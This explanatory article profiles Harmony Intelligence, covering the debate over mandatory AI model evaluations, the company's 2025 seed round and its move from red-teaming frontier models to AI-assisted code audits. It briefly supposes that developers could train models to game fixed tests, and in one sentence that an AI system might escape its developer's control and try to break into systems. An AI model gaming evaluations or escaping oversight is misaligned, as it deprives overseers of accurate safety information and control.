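In October 2024 Pour also called it "a big issue" that evaluations were still voluntary, which an institute without regulatory powers would not change. He wanted evaluations and audits to become mandatory "on some level" so that labs would have a reason to prioritise them. A lab that commissions a demanding test pays for it, may have to delay a release and may get bad results, while a competitor that skips the test avoids all three. When testing is voluntary, the lab can also choose the tester and the test, and decide whether anyone else sees the result. The public seems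 sympathetic to mandatory audits before release, which were the second most popular priority for AI policy in a University of Queensland survey that Good Ancestors cited to the committee.

Pour's complaint is now out of date in the European Union. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, including by red-teaming them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself and fine companies that break the rules. Companies can still do their own testing under the Act, so evaluation by an outsider such as Harmony is not always required.

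In the United States, no federal law requires these tests. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily promised the White House that their own staff and outside experts would test new models before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers of the most advanced models take part in a federal testing programme before release, but Congress has not passed it.

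Pour conceded in the same talk that the science of evaluation is "still really weak", which is the starting point for the best argument against making tests mandatory. Testers have no principled way to decide which risks to measure, and little idea how well they have covered the ones they choose. If a law allowed companies to release any model that passed a fixed set of tests, a model that passed would have official approval even if it had a danger the tests didn't cover. Developers could also train their models specifically to do well on those tests. The Kingston AI Group, a group of Australian AI professors, told the committee it wanted an audit body that could adapt as models changed, instead of "a static legislated set of requirements".

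This is a good argument against a legal pass mark, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to let outsiders test their models and to publish the findings. Even a crude test can reveal a danger that the developer missed, and nobody has to treat a clean result as proof of safety. Pour's phrase "on some level" is compatible with such a rule. The rule would also help improve the weak science, since researchers can't learn from results that only the client sees, and the results of Harmony's private work seem to have stayed with its clients.

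## Harmony Intelligence's turn to cyber defence, 2025 to 2026

### The seed round

In March 2025 Harmony Intelligence announced that it had raised US$3 million in seed funding to build AI that defends organisations against hackers. Airtree led the round, and more than 30 other investors joined, including First Row Partners, Maxwell Capital and Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*. FinTech Global's *AI cybersecurity startup Harmony Intelligence secures $3m seed round* also lists among the investors the chief executive of Adept AI, Canva's head of global AI policy and a former chief technology officer who may have known Pour's and Browne's work at Plaid. Airtree dates its investment to 2024, when Pour was still describing Harmony as a tester of AI models.

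Stockhead's *Australian AI hacking helper attracts big investors*, an interview reprinted from The Australian, put the company's value at more than A$10 million. Pour and Browne planned to spend the money on expanding the business and to release their product within six months. They were at the "design partner stage", in which a few early customers help shape a product. Startup Daily reported that Harmony would hire software engineers and security experts. Harmony Intelligence's later job advertisement, *Full-Stack Engineer*, listed an American salary of US$150,000 to US$250,000. Five engineers at that rate would cost up to US$1.25 million a year, excluding AI model costs, so the round could support a small team for a few years.

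### The founders' argument

Pour told Stockhead that he had followed AI since about 2014 and had come to believe it was arriving faster than the world could prepare for it. Harmony was working mainly on the danger of AI systems that hack as well as the best human attackers. Such a system could do in minutes what takes a human researcher hours, days or weeks, and it could run continuously. Defenders could use the same speed. If a programmer accidentally introduced a vulnerability into a company's software, an automated tester might find it within minutes.

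In Harmony's release, Browne made the stronger prediction that AI-powered attacks would overwhelm traditional security by exploiting flaws "faster than human teams can patch them", and that only defences using AI could move faster. Harmony planned an automated penetration testing product, which would keep attacking a customer's systems and report the weaknesses it found.

Harmony supported this argument with figures about a different kind of attack. It said that over half of American and British businesses had been targets of deepfake scams, which use fake video or audio of real people, and that 43% had fallen victim. Its example was the engineering firm Arup, which lost US$25 million to fraudsters impersonating senior executives. In this kind of fraud, the criminal persuades an employee to make a payment they are allowed to make. The payment software works as designed, so searching its code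 for flaws wouldn't help. Requiring staff to confirm large payments by calling a known number would do more.

The 43% figure also changed as reporters repeated it. Mitchell (2025), in *Harmony raises USD $3 million to boost AI cyber defences*, described it as a rate of "successful breaches", and Startup Daily reported that deepfake scams succeed 43% of the time. A business that fell for one scam in fifty would still count as a victim, so the success rate could be far lower than 43%. Harmony didn't name the survey or make clear whether the figure covered all businesses or only those that scammers had targeted. Browne's forecast could still be right, but the publicity offered almost no evidence for it.

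### From evaluations to audits

Harmony Intelligence wrote in an early hiring post that it was "specifically focused" on reducing catastrophic risk through evaluations, red-teaming and audits of AI. The company's description on Airtree's jobs board called evaluations and red-teaming its "initial focus".

By March 2025 Harmony was presenting itself as a builder of defensive AI, but it still offered to test models. Its release mentioned cybersecurity tests of frontier models for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A profile of Pour from about the same time, reproduced by the funding directory Founder Lodge, invited enquiries about "cyber evals" as well as defensive products.

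The company then seems to have tried several ideas. A directory entry on Kscope lists an agent that finds flaws and proposes fixes, a tool that submits security updates to a company's code, an assistant for IT staff, and cyber evaluations. The list is weak evidence because much of the page is placeholder text, but it is consistent with a Harmony Intelligence job advertisement, apparently from about October 2025, for an engineer who would prototype ideas and help shape "early product direction". By then, the six months that Pour and Browne had allowed for a release had passed.

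By about March 2026, Pour's Stackforce profile described the business as "AI-powered, human-verified white-box security audits" and didn't mention testing AI models. An undated Built In Chicago listing describes the product as a security review for web apps and APIs. It lists five employees at Harmony, the same number as in the team photograph that accompanied the funding interview.

The move to cyber defence changed Harmony's market more than its technology. Harmony already tested models' hacking abilities. In these evaluations, a model attacks a practice system to show what it can do, whereas in an AI-assisted audit it looks for weaknesses in a customer's real software. Both require an agent with suitable tools and a reliable way to tell whether it has found a real weakness, so Harmony could probably reuse much of its engineering. AI labs and governments buy evaluations, but any company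 with a web app might buy an audit.

Neither founder seems to have explained publicly why evaluations disappeared from the company's description. The closest thing to a reason is a recruitment notice in which Harmony Intelligence describes AI risks in cybersecurity as its "present focus". The company wrote that AI was causing a "tectonic shift" in the field and that protection from cyberattacks was necessary for a safe future. Pour had similarly called cybersecurity "the first part" of a larger problem. These statements explain an interest in cybersecurity, but not the move from testing models to auditing other companies' software.

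### How the audit works

A penetration tester usually tests a running system from outside, while a white-box auditor reads the source code. The methods overlap because some customers give penetration testers their code.

Suppose an online shop shows a customer's invoice at a web address ending in 1042. The code checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor. An outside tester will find the mistake only by trying another invoice number, while an auditor can see that the check is missing and search the rest of the code for the same error. However, the outside tester can prove the flaw is real by opening a stranger's invoice. A flaw that looks serious in the code may be harmless if another part of the system blocks the attack. Hacktron, which sells a similar AI-assisted audit, also argues that access to the code shows how data moves through an app and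 what its business rules are, which are hard to work out from outside.

CyberSecTools, a directory of security products, gives the fullest description of Harmony's audit. An agent based on a large language model reviews the customer's code, which can be in any major programming language. The audit also covers the infrastructure the app runs on, and it uses the business context to rank findings by importance. Harmony's security experts then check the agent's findings and remove false alarms. Customers don't have to adopt a new tool, and Harmony says it doesn't train AI on their code.

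Harmony's public descriptions don't explain how the agent searches. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, has described its own method in more detail. Three agents study the code and write an account of its structure. Then, for each class of attack, another agent tries to break the code, and further agents try to disprove its findings. A fresh agent checks the remaining findings against the source code. Harmony may use similar steps, but it advertises the human check at the end.

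That check was worth paying for in 2025. The code-auditing firm SRLabs reported in *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025) that about 80% of AI findings were false positives. At that rate, an expert who takes an hour to check each finding spends about five hours for every real flaw. Newer models probably raise fewer false alarms, but Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes eleven experts who spent a month with a much stronger model and still found that human expertise was necessary to use its findings to reduce risk. SRLabs likewise argues that AI can produce findings faster than people can verify them. Both companies sell security expertise, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it matches how Harmony designed its service.

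The human check also makes the service slower than the one Pour described in 2025, which would test continuously and catch a new vulnerability within minutes. CyberSecTools describes the service as a managed audit. Hacktron, whose researchers also review its agents' findings, delivers most reports within five days. An audit can still remove flaws before criminals find them, but it can't respond to an attack at machine speed, which was central to the founders' case for using AI.

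### Evidence of results

None of the trade reports, directories and job listings about Harmony names an audit customer, credits the company with a particular vulnerability or includes an independent test of its agent. There doesn't seem to be any news coverage of the company from late 2026 either. The lack of published vulnerabilities is only weak evidence against the product, because clients usually fix flaws in private software quietly. Named customers or an audit of open-source software that outsiders could check would be better evidence about the product.

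Results from others suggest the method can work. Security Arsenal's *GlobaLeaks Security Audit* (2026) describes an AI-assisted review of GlobaLeaks, a whistleblowing platform that had been through six professional audits in thirteen years. The review found 29 more flaws for US$3,140 in model fees, or about $108 each, not counting the reviewers' time. This makes Harmony's product more plausible but also easier to copy. A customer with good engineers could run a similar review itself, as Cloudflare does.

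### The forecast and the evidence of 2026

By 2026 AI had made software flaws easier to find, as the founders had expected. The GlobaLeaks review is one example, and Claude Mythos Preview also produced many findings in Tenable's tests. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, so a company that has never examined its code closely is in more danger than before.

It is harder to show that AI-powered attacks have overwhelmed traditional security. A headline in Fortune's *Intelligence* section on 28 November 2026 reported a new wave of attacks, with military and spy agencies among the targets, after a "Black October" hacking spree. It did not attribute either to AI. A rise in AI-powered attacks wouldn't by itself show that ordinary precautions had failed, because many organisations neglect them.

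Browne had better grounds for worrying about how quickly people can patch flaws. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a growing gap between finding flaws, which is getting faster, and patching them, which is still difficult and needs human work. Once a patch is released, users are slow to install it, while attackers can quickly turn it into a working attack. Using more AI to find flaws doesn't solve either problem and may add to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

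Some of the remedies don't depend on AI. The newsletter mentions that the Chrome browser's developers release fixes continuously and that cloud providers can add protections across their own networks. Small open-source projects can't easily do either. They can write a fix privately on the code-sharing site GitHub, but then lose access to their usual automated tests.

Slow patching is less of a problem for Harmony's customers, because the owner of a web app can usually fix the code on its own servers and protect every user at once. By contrast, a flaw in a shared software library may affect hundreds of products, and the library's maintainer can't update them all. Harmony also ranks its findings, so a customer with little time can fix the most serious flaws first. An AI-assisted audit is a sensible precaution for these customers, but neither faster discovery of flaws nor slow patching shows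 that only AI can protect them.

### Is cyber defence AI safety work?

Harmony's mission stayed much the same while its product changed. It still aims to help humanity flourish safely as AI advances, and its job advertisement describes the work as "AI safety and security". There is a good argument for that description. A lab can learn from an evaluation that a model is dangerous before releasing it, but nobody can recall an open model once criminals have downloaded it. Fixing a flaw protects against every attacker who would have used it, whichever model they have, and against any AI system that escapes its developer's control and tries to break in the same way.

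But the audits cover much less of the original problem. They don't address biological weapons or the manipulation of people, both of which Harmony once planned to test for. A lab or government can use an evaluation to decide whether a model is safe to release, while a company uses an audit to find out what is wrong with its own software. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for audits, and other firms already sell them, so Harmony's five people would probably be harder to replace as independent testers of frontier models than as auditors.

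Harmony may still test models privately, but in 2026 it presents itself publicly as a security business with a safety mission. How much its audits reduce catastrophic risk depends largely on whose software it examines. In 2025 it promised to protect "critical infrastructure". Finding a serious flaw in a hospital's or power company's systems could prevent harm to many people, while auditing an ordinary online shop mostly protects the shop and its customers.
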